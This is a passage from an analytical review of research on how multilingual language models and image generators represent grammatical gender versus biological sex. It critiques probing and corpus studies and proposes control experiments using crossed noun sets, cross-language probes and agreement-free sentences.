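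A direction that controls the pronoun in these four languages must respond to the person's sex, but Boguraev and colleagues use the term "nominal gender" when they discuss what their method found.

In control tests, a direction learned for gender had much less effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give", and on the other two constructions, so it doesn't change predictions indiscriminately. But a direction for noun class and a direction for sex would both produce this result.

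Languages with more training text tended to share more with the other languages, and this correlation was stronger for gender (0.72) than for number (0.23) or the third construction (0.20). A lack of data might affect gender more than number because a model has to learn from its text which names belong to men and which to women. But with at most 13 languages per construction, the difference could easily be chance.

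### Usable information in seven languages

The experiments with first names provide little evidence about noun class because they include only people. Schröter and Basirat (2025) have the opposite problem in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They used nouns of all kinds, labelled by class, and concluded that what languages share is meaning.

They took nouns in Arabic, Beja, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian from the treebanks, and extracted their contextual vectors from every layer of mBERT. Each language had 5,151 nouns except Beja, a Cushitic language of north-east Africa, which had 555. They measured transfer by usable information, the amount by which a simple classifier reduces uncertainty about the answer:

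I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is a noun's gender and X is its vector. H(Y) is the uncertainty for someone who knows only how common each gender is. H(Y | X) is the classifier's average penalty, where the penalty for a noun is −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct gender. The measure is called "usable" information because it counts only what this kind of classifier can extract. For transfer, the classifier learns from nouns in one language, and the penalty is averaged over nouns in another.

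In Italian, for example, 55 per cent of the nouns are masculine and 45 per cent feminine, so H(Y) is 0.99 bits. If a probe always gave the correct class a probability of 90 per cent, its penalty would be 0.15 bits and the usable information 0.84 bits. A probe that is confident and often wrong can have a penalty larger than H(Y), making the result negative. Schröter and Basirat set negative results to zero.

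Arabic and Italian transferred best to other languages, and Arabic transferred best of all to Italian. In most cases, gender information rose from the lowest layer to a peak between layers 9 and 11 of 12. Earlier studies had found that lower layers mainly encode form and higher layers mainly encode meaning, so Schröter and Basirat conclude that languages share "abstract semantic features" that drive gender.

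The rise through the layers could also come from context, since higher layers have had more opportunity to collect information from the rest of the sentence, including articles and adjectives that agree with the noun. Schröter and Basirat argue that such cues can't help across languages, because an Italian article never appears in an Arabic sentence. But mBERT may represent Italian "la" and Arabic feminine endings similarly, and a probe trained on one language could then use agreement to classify nouns in the other. The score for Italian rose only from 0.82 in the lower layers to 0.88 in the upper ones, which extra context could well explain.

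### Could nouns for people carry the transfer?

If "semantic" is the right word, the shared meaning could be sex. Schröter and Basirat do not mention excluding nouns for people, whereas Xiao and Li removed them from their lists. A probe trained on Arabic might label the Italian words for "mother" and "brother" correctly because it detects sex, but label other nouns only at chance.

A rough calculation suggests that this would not be enough. Suppose a probe labels every noun for a person correctly and with certainty, and for all other nouns predicts only the overall shares of the classes. In Italian, each noun for a person then provides about one bit of information, so the usable information in bits roughly equals the share of such nouns. Greek transferred to Italian with a score of about 0.3, which would require about 30 per cent of Italian nouns to denote people. In German, which has three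 classes and an H(Y) of 1.54 bits, the same score would require about 20 per cent. Both figures seem high for general text, and stronger transfer, such as from Arabic to Italian, would require an even larger share.

Real probes are also unlikely to give such even probabilities for nouns for things. If a probe gives one class a probability of 90 per cent and is right only half the time, its average penalty is 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 more than for guessing evenly between two equal classes. If 20 per cent of nouns are for people and 80 per cent are for things, the nouns for people would add 0.2 bits to the score and the nouns for things would subtract 0.59. The score would then be negative and would appear as zero.

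A clearly positive score therefore suggests that the probe did better than chance on nouns for things, although it could have been unsure about most of them. These numbers are approximate because Schröter and Basirat weighted the penalties, but nouns for people probably don't account for all of the transfer.

The remainder could still involve meaning without involving sex. Names of qualities are feminine in French, Spanish and German, as "la masculinité", "la masculinidad" and "die Männlichkeit" show. If a probe learns this from one language, it will get many such nouns right in another. It would then label "la masculinité" feminine because the word means a quality. So even if Schröter and Basirat are right about shared semantics, the probe may not be detecting anything related to sex.

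### Danish, Beja and an odd result for German

Danish could have been a useful test of whether transfer between other languages depends on sex, because its common and neuter classes don't distinguish male from female. Transfer to and from Danish was poor, but the mismatch in labels would cause that whatever the vectors contain. A probe trained on masculine and feminine Italian nouns was never trained on the label "common", so it can't give the right answer for 69 per cent of the Danish nouns.

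The related languages Swedish, Danish and Dutch provide a fairer comparison because all three divide their nouns into common and neuter, so noun class can transfer between them without information about sex. Schröter and Basirat cite earlier work by Veeman and Basirat, who found that static vectors encode gender in overlapping ways in these languages. However, many words in the three languages share an origin and may have kept the same class, so the result might not extend to Arabic and Italian.

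Beja is a more surprising case because mBERT's training text contained none of it. Arabic still transferred fairly well, followed by Italian. Schröter and Basirat see this as evidence of universal patterns of gender assignment, though they mention that Beja has loanwords from Arabic. A model not trained on Beja should have very little information about what its nouns mean, so shared meaning, whether about sex or something else, is a puzzling explanation. Loanwords or cues in the words' form seem more likely.

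There is also very little Beja data. The test used a tenth of the nouns, about 56, and only about 14 would be feminine, so a few loanwords could noticeably change the result.

Schröter and Basirat could not explain why Italian nouns were more informative about German gender than German nouns were. Italian has no neuter, so a probe trained on Italian cannot learn that class, but 22 per cent of the German nouns are neuter. The result might therefore depend on how the calculation treated neuter nouns. If it left them out of the penalty but kept them in H(Y), the score would rise by about half a bit, and the German result would not be evidence for or against shared meaning.

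### Why transfer scores are hard to compare

Differences in transfer between languages can also come from differences in how well the probes work. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) examined this in 17 languages, using probes that separate sentences with correct subject-verb agreement from incorrect ones. The probes transferred less well between languages with more distant grammars (correlation −0.66), which looked like evidence that similar languages share more of their representation.

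But the probes for the more distant languages also did worse on their own language. In Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Urdu they did no better than guessing. A probe that fails in its own language has nothing to transfer, and leaving out these four languages weakened the correlation to −0.47. Rahbar points out that this also narrowed the range of distances, which can itself weaken a correlation, so we can't tell from the data how much of the pattern came from bad probes.

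The same caution applies to Schröter and Basirat's results. Their Arabic and Italian probes worked well within their own languages, so a failed probe does not explain the strong transfer from these two. The Greek and Russian probes extracted less information even within their own languages, which makes their poor transfer harder to interpret. It might reflect the probes as much as any difference in how the model represents gender.

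Rahbar also shows how easily such studies can overstate the certainty of their results. The 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs, and each language appears in 32 of them. Rahbar tested whether adding a direction from one language had less effect on more distant languages. Treating the pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, but treating the languages as the units gave p = 0.155, which is not significant. Schröter and Basirat report a p-value of about one in a billion for the difference between upper and lower layers, but they count pairs drawn from only seven languages. The rise through the layers may well be real, since it appears in most of the pairs, but it is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

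More reliable probes would not by themselves separate noun class from sex. Schröter and Basirat could help separate the two by using their existing data to calculate the transfer score for inanimate nouns alone.

### Prompts that already contain the answer

Researchers can make the same mistake when they sort a model's output into male and female words. Xiao and Li object that the labels in EuroGEST, a benchmark of gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, treat grammatical and semantic gender as the same thing.

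*Micro-experiment*, an informal study by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, shows how this happens. It examines Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to the next word. After "Mary was a young", the most likely words included "woman" and "girl", and after "John was a young" they included "man" and "boy". Among the features that contributed most, gender-related ones supplied 73.8 per cent of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8 per cent for "man".

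Steering gave a similar result. A slight push against the female features changed "woman" to "man", while much stronger pushes against the male features never produced a female noun. Eggsyntax suggests that the model treats people as male by default and needs extra evidence to treat someone as female. The experiment covers only two sentences, but it does concern sex rather than grammatical gender, because "young" and "a" don't agree with English nouns in gender.

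Grammatical gender confounded the attempt to extend the test to other languages. The German prompt was "Die Person war ein junger" (The person was a young), and 81 per cent of the probability went to words that eggsyntax counted as male, with none for female ones. But "ein junger" is masculine, so "Frau" (woman) would be ungrammatical after it, and even a model with no assumption about the person's sex should avoid it. One of the words counted as male was "Mensch", a masculine noun that means a human being of either sex.

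The first French prompt had a similar flaw. A reader pointed out that it contained "ma" (my), which normally goes with feminine nouns. Eggsyntax replaced the prompt with "Cette enveloppe contient une lettre de notre" (This envelope contains a letter from our), where "notre" goes with nouns of either gender. Male words such as "ami" (friend) and "directeur" then received 16 per cent of the probability and female words none. But "directeur" can also be the default form for a person of unknown sex.

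The Spanish prompt, "Esa persona era mi" (That person was my), was the only one to favour female words, with 25 per cent for words such as "madre" (mother) and 16 per cent for words such as "padre" (father). The grammar allows both, because "mi" is the same before masculine and feminine nouns. But "persona" is feminine, and its grammatical gender may have pulled the model towards "madre". People may also write about their mothers more often than their fathers in sentences like this. Replacing "persona" with the masculine "individuo" would be an easy check.

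Eggsyntax later advised readers to ignore this part of the discussion and acknowledged that the male words might be "purely grammatical defaults". The update in the main post still lists German and French as defaulting to male and Spanish to female.

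## Does grammatical gender itself suggest male or female?

The methods described so far assume that the grammatical gender of a noun like "table" has nothing to do with sex. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in machine translation, also treats the gender of inanimate nouns as purely a matter of word form, and concludes that these nouns are no use for measuring social bias.

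If people think of a bridge as slightly more feminine when their word for it is feminine, and write about it that way, a model trained on their texts would learn the same link. Part of the overlap between grammatical gender and sex in the model's vectors would then be a fact about the language rather than a measurement error.

In the vector model, where a noun for a thing has the vector g·a + t·b, the objection is that t, the noun's link with women, depends partly on its class g:

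t = t₀ + λg

Here t₀ is the link that comes from the noun's meaning, and λ is whatever class adds to it. The noun's vector is then

g(a + λb) + t₀b

If λ is zero, class contributes only a. If λ is positive, class pushes every feminine noun slightly towards female, whatever the noun means.

### Keys and bridges

The best-known evidence for a positive λ is a 2003 experiment by Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips. According to *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019), the researchers chose 24 nouns for objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish, and asked native speakers of each language for the first three adjectives that came to mind. English speakers then rated each adjective as masculine or feminine. The ratings tended to match the noun's gender in the participant's native language, even though the experiment took place in English.

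German and Spanish speakers described the same objects differently, so the objects themselves cannot explain the difference. According to Washington City Paper's *German Bridges Are Girls, Spanish Bridges Are Boys*, German speakers, whose word "Brücke" is feminine, called a bridge beautiful, elegant, fragile or slender. Spanish speakers, whose "puente" is masculine, called it towering, sturdy, dangerous or strong. The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. Begley, in *What's in a Word*, lists "hard", "heavy" and "jagged" among the German speakers' descriptions of a key, and "golden", "intricate", "little" and "lovely" among the Spanish speakers'.

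Kann gives a different list of words that Spanish speakers used to describe a key. The list is "beautiful", "elegant" and "fragile", which Washington City Paper attributes to German speakers describing a bridge. It is hard to check who is right because the researchers summarised the experiment in a book chapter but never published it in full.

Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried and failed twice to reproduce the result. One attempt used word association, like the original. In the other, people saw a word and then decided as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a word, which people usually do faster when the two are related. Mickan and colleagues concluded that the original result came from either an undocumented detail of the procedure or chance. The two failures leave very little support for the original result, though they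 don't prove that λ is zero in people.

The wider research is also disputed. *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects* describes a 2019 systematic review by Samuel, Cole and Eacott as sceptical that grammatical gender affects how people think of objects. Many experiments find that speakers are sensitive to grammatical gender. For example, their brain responses change when an article or adjective has the wrong gender for its noun. But this shows only that speakers keep track of noun class, which they must do to speak correctly, not that they think of tables as female.

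In *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics*, Boroditsky and Schmidt (2000) asked both whether grammatical gender affects meaning and whether languages assign gender arbitrarily. If the assignment isn't arbitrary, a noun's meaning may influence both its gender and the adjectives people use with it. Gender and adjectives would then be correlated even if gender had no effect on anyone's thinking.

### Adjectives in large collections of text

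Language models learn from what people write, so if German speakers think of bridges as feminine but this never affects their writing, a model can't learn the association.

Kann looked for such an effect in Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Like McCurdy and Serbetçi, Kann removed agreement by replacing words with their dictionary forms, so that "la llave bonita" (the pretty key) became "el llave bonito". Kann then trained static vectors on the altered text and tested whether a classifier could predict the grammatical gender of nouns for things from their vectors.

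With the original text, the classifier was up to 30 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. It was not significantly more accurate than that baseline in any language when the words were reduced to their dictionary forms. If writers had described feminine nouns with systematically different words, the classifier should have been able to use those differences.

A second test by Kann measured how well a single direction in the vectors matched noun class. In French, the correlation was 0.85 using the original text and 0.07 using dictionary forms. But when Kann changed only the words around the nouns, the correlation was 0.42 in Russian and 0.33 in Slovak. Kann reports that neither is significant, which is surprising because a correlation of 0.42 is normally significant with as few as 50 nouns.

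Case endings may explain the two high values. In both languages, most masculine nouns for things have the same form as subject and as object, while many feminine nouns have a separate form for the object. The basic form of a masculine noun therefore occurs in more grammatical roles, and its vector could reveal its grammatical gender for that reason alone.

Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, did find a relationship. They also used dictionary forms from Wikipedia, but measured the mutual information between a noun's gender G and the adjective A that describes it:

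MI(G; A) = Σ p(g, a) log₂ [p(g, a) / (p(g) p(a))]

The sum runs over all genders and adjectives. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the adjective reduces uncertainty about the gender, and it is zero if the two are independent.

| Language | Adjectives of nouns for things (bits) | Adjectives of nouns for people and animals (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Italian | 0.050 | 0.132 |
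| Polish | 0.023 | 0.062 |
| Portuguese | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| Russian | 0.052 | 0.085 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.111 |

All these values are statistically significant. Spanish has two genders, so the uncertainty is at most one bit, and an adjective removes roughly 7 per cent of it when the noun names a thing. Verbs carried some information too, ranging from 0.009 bits in Spanish to 0.044 in Russian when the noun was the direct object. The noun's number and case, which Williams and colleagues used as a baseline, carried less than 0.001 bits.

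Williams and colleagues do not claim that gender causes the choice of adjective or that the adjectives reflect stereotypes. Adjectives would help predict a noun's gender even if languages assigned gender at random, because certain adjectives tend to occur with certain nouns. In Spanish, "colgante" (hanging) often describes a bridge, as in "puente colgante" (suspension bridge). Because "puente" is masculine, "colgante" helps predict masculine gender, even though hanging has no connection to being male.

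A significance test can allow for this by shuffling the genders of whole nouns. Williams and colleagues shuffled genders 10,000 times, but they had already discarded the nouns' identities, so they probably shuffled individual occurrences instead. If so, their test would count "colgante" as evidence of a relationship.

### Why controlling for meaning changes the result

Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate the effect of a noun's gender from that of its meaning. In their causal model, the noun's meaning influences both its gender and the adjectives used with it, and gender may also influence the adjectives.

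A small example shows why meaning matters. Suppose that half of all nouns name qualities and half name tools, and that 80 per cent of the qualities but only 20 per cent of the tools are feminine. Suppose also that "remarkable" makes up 10 per cent of the adjectives used with qualities and 2 per cent of those used with tools, whatever the noun's gender. Its share among feminine nouns is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

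while among masculine nouns it is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

"Remarkable" is more than twice as common with feminine nouns, although gender has no effect on its use. To find the effect of gender itself, we have to compare the same mix of meanings in both genders. When half the nouns in each gender name qualities and half name tools, the share is 6 per cent for both genders.

Stańczak and colleagues made this adjustment for every adjective. The ordinary share of adjective a among nouns of gender g is

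p(a | g) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n | g)

where n is a noun's meaning. They replaced the last factor with p(n), the frequency of the meaning among all nouns:

p(a | do(g)) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n)

The "do" means the formula describes what would happen if someone set the gender and left the meaning unchanged. The mutual information is then recalculated from these adjusted shares.

The study covered nouns for things in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, and represented their meaning in two ways. The first was a static vector trained on dictionary forms with all adjectives removed. The second came from WordNet, a database that records relations between words, such as which things are kinds or parts of others. The adjustment reduced the mutual information from between 0.24 and 0.55 to below 0.001 in every case. In Spanish, it fell from 0.238 to 0.00005 with the static vectors.

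The remaining relationship is very small, but when Stańczak and colleagues compared their results with those of models trained on shuffled genders, the difference was statistically significant in all five languages. Their abstract nevertheless calls the relationship insignificant.

This is good evidence that we can learn almost nothing about λ from the raw correlation between gender and adjectives, but weaker evidence that λ is zero. German texts never use "Brücke" as a masculine noun, so any estimate of the adjectives it would take if it were masculine is an extrapolation. Since each noun has its own vector and only one gender, a model can learn the noun's adjectives from the vector without using the gender.

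The Polish result suggests that the WordNet vectors may have worked mainly as labels for individual nouns. Similarity between the Polish vectors correlated at only 0.09 with people's judgements of similarity in meaning. Such a poor measure of meaning should have left much of the relationship in place, but the mutual information fell from 0.533 to less than 0.000001.

The method also assumes that meaning influences gender but not the reverse. If speaking German changed how people think of bridges, a vector trained on German text could already include that change as part of the word's "meaning", and controlling for meaning would hide it. The WordNet vectors are less open to this objection because they don't come from ordinary usage.

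McCurdy and Serbetçi avoid the extrapolation by comparing objects whose nouns have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The effect of class on those nouns almost disappeared when dictionary forms were used. Together with Kann's results, this suggests that λ is small in ordinary text, at least on average.

It could still be larger for some nouns. Stańczak and colleagues suggest looking at artifacts and body parts, the kinds of noun that make up the crossed sets with "cravate" and "prostate". Their own list had fewer than 1,000 nouns in each language and left out rare ones.

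### Adjectives chosen by language models

Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, repeated the adjective experiment with two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. They asked the models to describe nouns in ten languages, 50 times per noun, and translated the adjectives into English to remove gender agreement. They then used a classifier to predict each noun's gender from the English adjectives. The lists had equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

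For Mistral, accuracy ranged from 54 per cent in Hindi to 69 per cent in Greek and averaged 62 per cent. When the classifier was trained only on the other nine languages, it averaged 58 per cent. Llama2's averages were slightly higher, at 65 and 59 per cent. Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the hypothesis of the 2003 experiment holds for language models.

Their method of choosing nouns makes this doubtful. They collected common nouns automatically and say they removed neuter nouns, but don't mention removing nouns for people. In Spanish, the adjectives that went mostly with masculine nouns included "brave" and "dedicated", which usually describe people. Word lists often give occupations in the masculine form, such as "médico" (doctor), so a classifier could learn that "dedicated" describes people and that nouns for people are mostly masculine, without detecting any link between objects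 and sex.

A fairly modest share of nouns for people would be enough to produce these results. If the classifier were right about 90 per cent of nouns for people and guessed on all other nouns, about 31 per cent of the nouns would have to denote people for it to average 62 per cent, and about 20 per cent for it to reach the 58 per cent seen in unseen languages.

The nouns' meanings could also account for some of the accuracy. Names of qualities tend to be feminine in several of these languages, so adjectives that suit them would point to feminine nouns. Translation may also have reintroduced some cues from gender agreement. Spanish "guapo" and "guapa" are forms of one adjective, but a translator will often choose "handsome" for the first and "pretty" for the second.

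Predicting a noun's grammatical gender from adjectives does not show that the adjectives suggest a sex. Mihaylov and Shtedritski did not have people rate the adjectives as masculine or feminine, as the 2003 experiment did. "Intricate" and "desolate" went mostly with feminine nouns in Spanish, but neither word obviously suggests a woman.

### Pictures of guards and gossips

Image generators make sex visible because the people they depict usually look like men or women. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested three generators with 200 nouns from French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. They chose nouns whose gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the feminine "sentinelle" (sentry) and the masculine "commérage" (gossip), and compared the pictures with those generated from the English and Chinese translations.

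Masculine nouns raised the share of pictures showing men to 73 per cent, from 22 per cent for the English translations. Feminine nouns had a much smaller effect, with women in 38 per cent of the pictures. The abstract gives the English figure as 28 per cent, but the detailed results average about 35 per cent, which fits the 3-point rise that Saeed and colleagues report elsewhere. With DALL-E 3, feminine German nouns reduced the share of women by 28 points.

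If noun class in general suggested sex, feminine nouns should have a similar effect in the other direction. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have worked harder to remove bias from English prompts, which would make the English pictures a misleading baseline, but they acknowledge that their data can't confirm this.

The experiment doesn't test whether a noun's grammatical gender makes a thing seem male or female, because the prompts describe a human. The French masculine template begins "Une photo du visage d'un seul" (A photo of the face of a single), followed by the noun and "engagé au travail, représenté par un humain" (engaged at work, represented by a human). "Un", "seul", "engagé" and "représenté" are all masculine, and French writers use these forms for men. The model may be responding to a description of a man rather than to the grammatical gender of "commérage" (gossip).

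Nouns for people probably also account for much of the effect. A third of the nouns are occupations and another third are personal traits. For Spanish occupations, the share of men in one generator's pictures rose from zero with the English prompts to 94 per cent with masculine Spanish nouns. One of the masculine nouns is "modelo" (model). "Un modelo" normally means a male model, and a woman is "una modelo", so a picture of a man is correct.

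Some masculine French nouns on the list have female lexical sex, such as "laideron" (ugly woman) and "tendron" (young girl). Their English glosses name a woman or girl outright, which weakens what could be a strong test. English prompts that used these glosses would have produced women almost every time, while a generator that didn't know the rare French word would have had only the masculine forms to go on. The list also gives "sage-femme" (midwife) and "starlette" as masculine, though both are feminine. Putting "un" before "sage-femme" may well suggest a male midwife.

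### Masculine forms for people in general

Grammatical gender affects the sex that readers infer when a masculine noun refers to people in general, a use linguists call the masculine generic. *Man Made Language Models* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) gives the example "Les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier" (The students took part in the workshop), where "étudiants" is masculine but can include women.

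Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues in English, French and German. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as social workers, and then a second sentence that mentioned, for example, women in the group. They had to judge quickly whether the second sentence made sense after the first. In English, their answers followed stereotypes, such as that beauticians are women and politicians are men. In French and German, where the first sentence used a masculine plural, readers tended to assume that even beauticians were men.

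This is a different process from the one proposed for bridges. French speakers can choose between "étudiant" and "étudiante", so their choice carries information about the person. Suppose that half of all students are women, and that writers use the masculine for every man and for 40 per cent of the women. The probability that a student described in the masculine is a man is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

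French writers can choose between "étudiant" and "étudiante", so a reader who infers a man from "étudiant" is right more often than not, without relying on any stereotype about students. Writers use the feminine "la sentinelle" for every sentry, so the noun's gender doesn't change the probability that the sentry is a man or a woman. "La table" is also feminine, but a table has no sex to infer.

Language models often use masculine generics. Doyen and Todirascu gave 10,000 general instructions in French to six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and filtered out answers about particular people. On average, 39.5 per cent of the answers contained at least one masculine generic. Among answers that included a noun for a person, the figure was 73.1 per cent. Neutral words such as "personne" and "individu" appeared in 10.7 per cent of the answers.

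The models probably learned this from people. In two sets of human-written answers, masculine generics averaged 64 and 61 per cent of the nouns for people in each answer, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the models. Doyen and Todirascu measured how often models use these forms, not what a model infers when it reads one. But a model trained on such text may well learn to treat "étudiants" as weak evidence of men and "étudiantes" as strong evidence of women.

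### What a probing study can assume

It is reasonable to assume that, on average, the class of a noun for a thing does little to suggest male or female. The studies of text found no clear effect after accounting for agreement and meaning, and the studies of models included too many nouns for people to show one. But a small λ is still possible, so researchers shouldn't assume it is exactly zero for every noun. Giving less weight to individual nouns with a sex association, as Xiao and Li do, would not remove a shift that all feminine nouns share.

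A small λ in people's writing also doesn't guarantee a small λ in a model. French uses "elle" for both women and tables, and a model might process both uses with partly shared mechanisms. This could link "table" to women inside the model even if no writer has ever thought of a table as female.

An overlap between two gender directions is not evidence that grammatical gender itself suggests male or female. In the vector model, the direction from words for men to words for women is a + b, and the direction from masculine to feminine nouns for things is a + λb. With the earlier values of |a|² = 4 and |b|² = 1, their cosine is 0.89 with no link (λ = 0) and 0.92 when λ is 0.1. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the noun class component, a, which both directions contain.

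The same caution applies to a probe for sex that scores "la cravate" (tie) as slightly more female than "le caleçon" (boxer shorts). The probe may be detecting noun class, or the model may associate the feminine noun a little more with women. A large difference is more likely to come from noun class, because the effect in text appears to be small.

For nouns that denote people, a study can't assume that masculine forms are neutral. If a probe labels "les étudiants" male, the label may reflect the noun's grammatical gender or the inference French readers make that the students are men.

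## Control conditions that separate the two

A probe that has learned to label "la mère" and "le père" may rely on the nouns' grammatical gender, the sex they denote or their endings. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the nouns, the language or the sentences. Each change rules out only some of the explanations, so a convincing experiment needs several changes, and no published study appears to combine them all. The full experiment below is a proposal with invented scores.

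### Changing the nouns

The easiest control changes only the test set. The researcher trains the probe for sex on the usual nouns, whose class and sex agree, then tests it on nouns whose class conflicts with the sex they are associated with, such as "la cravate" (tie) and "le soutien-gorge" (bra). If the probe labels most of these by class, its high accuracy on ordinary nouns is not evidence that it detects sex.

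A poor result could also mean that the probe doesn't transfer from the training nouns, which name people, to the test nouns, which name clothes. The test should therefore also include clothing nouns whose class and association agree, such as "la jupe" (skirt) and "le caleçon" (boxer shorts). A probe that labels these correctly but gets the dissociating nouns wrong relies on class or endings, while one that is at chance on both sets has failed to transfer. Even a probe that labels every dissociating noun correctly can give class some weight if the sex signal is stronger, as the vector model showed.

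Training the probe on a crossed noun set goes further, because class then predicts sex no better than chance. It also guards against the failure that Kumar and colleagues described, which requires class to give the right answer for all the training nouns nearest the boundary. They prove that this condition is necessary when the intended property lies along a single direction. In a crossed set, class gives the wrong answer for half the nouns, so the condition will rarely be met unless the sex signal is weaker in nouns whose class matches their sex.

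Training a new probe on a crossed set shows whether the vectors contain information about sex that doesn't depend on grammatical gender. To find out what information an older probe relied on, the researcher has to apply that probe to the crossed nouns.

### Using other languages

Another way to keep grammatical gender out of the training labels is to train the probe for sex in a language without it, then apply the probe to French nouns for things. Turkish and Finnish are stricter controls than English because each uses a single pronoun for "he" and "she". In a multilingual model, the vector for English "she" may be close to the one for French "elle", which also refers to tables. A probe trained on Turkish "anne" (mother) and "baba" (father) can't have learned this link from its examples.

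If such a probe consistently scores feminine French nouns for things as more female than masculine ones, the model's direction for sex probably overlaps with its direction for noun class. Gonen and colleagues showed that an English probe transfers well to French, but they tested it only on biographies of people, where noun class and sex agree.

The feminine nouns might also have slightly more female meanings, which the researcher can correct for by subtracting the score of each noun's English translation. The correction is probably small in French. When Mihaylov and Shtedritski trained a classifier on adjectives for nouns in nine other languages, it predicted the class of French nouns with only 54.8 per cent accuracy. A score difference of zero is informative only if the probe can still tell "mère" from "père" in French.

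Translations with opposite genders can hold meaning nearly constant while class changes. The sun is "le soleil" in French and "die Sonne" in German, and the moon is "la lune" and "der Mond". German vectors might score higher than French ones in general, so the researcher needs nouns that differ in both directions. Let S be a probe's score, a the weight of noun class, and L the general difference between German and French. Then

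S(Sonne) − S(soleil) = 2a + L

S(lune) − S(Mond) = 2a − L

and the average of the two is 2a. This assumes that class has the same weight in both languages. McCurdy and Serbetçi used such pairs with static vectors, and the design would work equally well with contextual ones. It rules out the meaning of "sun" as an explanation, but the endings change along with the class. It also says nothing about how much weight the probe gives to sex.

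Danish and Swedish are useful controls because their common and neuter genders don't separate male from female. The Danish words for "man" and "woman" are both common ("en mand", "en kvinde"), so a probe that tells them apart can't be relying on grammatical gender. It could still rely on endings that mark women, such as -inde in "lærerinde" (female teacher), so the researcher should leave those words out. Even then, a good result shows only that the model represents sex in Danish, and a French probe could still mix sex with grammatical gender.

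The same languages allow a test of noun class without male and female, but spelling is a serious alternative explanation for a probe's success. Listo Zec (2023), in *Grammatical gender in Swedish is predictable using recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to predict the class of Swedish nouns from their letters alone. It was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always answering "common". That is slightly better than the classifiers Veeman and Basirat trained on word vectors, although the word lists differ. *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (2020) gives two examples of spelling cues, the suffix -eri, which usually makes a noun neuter, and -het, which usually makes it common. Most Swedish and Danish nouns for living beings are also common, so a probe for class might be detecting animacy instead.

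### Holding the ending constant

Some French endings occur in both masculine and feminine nouns. "La victoire" (victory) and "la baignoire" (bathtub) are feminine, while "le laboratoire" and "le territoire" are masculine. A probe that can sort new nouns in -oire by gender must be using more than those final letters. A few pairs of nouns, such as "le livre" (book) and "la livre" (pound), or "le voile" (veil) and "la voile" (sail), have identical spelling, so spelling can't separate them. Their meanings differ, however, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to distinguish them.

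The researcher still needs a crossed set, because holding the ending constant does not separate class from sex. Ideally, each group of nouns with the same ending would contain all four combinations of class and sex association, but French probably has too few suitable nouns. It is more realistic to make the endings equally informative about class in every group.

Published tests often let a noun's ending, its grammatical gender and the sex of the person it describes change together. Xiao and Li tested whether removing their grammatical direction left the difference between men and women intact. They used 100 pairs of occupation nouns in each language, such as "acteur" and "actrice", and excluded occupations with one form for both sexes. All three properties change in every remaining pair, so any of them could explain a difference that survives the removal.

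### Removing agreement from the sentence

Articles and adjectives near a noun can reveal its class even if the model has stored nothing about that noun's class. French plurals make it easy to hide this information. "Les" is the same for both classes, and so are adjectives such as "rouge" (red) and "célèbre" (famous), so "les cravates rouges" and "les caleçons rouges" contain no gendered agreement. One could rewrite Xiao and Li's templates, which describe each noun as mentioned or observed in a text, this way. German plurals work too, because "die" precedes plural nouns of all three genders. In Spanish, "los" and "las" show the class, so a singular with "mi" (my) is better.

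Comparing a probe's scores on sentences with and without agreement shows how much agreement contributes. Any gender information the probe still detects without agreement may be stored with the noun or come from its ending. Removing agreement from the test sentences does not remove what the model learned from the millions of training sentences that contained it.

Adjectives offer a further comparison because some describe people far more often than others. "Plénier" and "plénière" (plenary) almost never do, so the difference between their vectors should mostly reflect grammatical agreement rather than sex. "Talentueux" and "talentueuse" (talented) usually describe people. Mickus, Bonami and Paperno, in *Distributional Effects of Gender Contrasts Across Categories*, compared such differences in static French vectors with those for noun pairs such as "candidat" and "candidate". Across 15,624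 adjective pairs, the more often an adjective described people, the more closely the difference between its masculine and feminine vectors resembled the difference for nouns.

This is good evidence that the line from "candidat" to "candidate" contains something beyond agreement. Sex is the natural explanation, though masculine and feminine words for people also differ in other ways. For example, Mickus and colleagues point out that until recently "ambassadrice" often meant an ambassador's wife.

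### Changing the person and keeping the noun

Nouns such as "la victime" keep their class whoever they refer to, so a change in score between "Paul est la victime" and "Claire est la victime" can't come from the noun's class or ending. Nouns such as "juge" (judge) don't work for this control. Kious, Abeillé and Bonami explain in *Type frequency as a predictor of gender mismatch acceptability* that readers infer the judge's sex from agreement, so "le juge" is a man and "la juge" a woman. Lists of "épicène" nouns can mislead because French linguists use the term for both kinds. Da Cunha and Le Draoulec separate the two senses.

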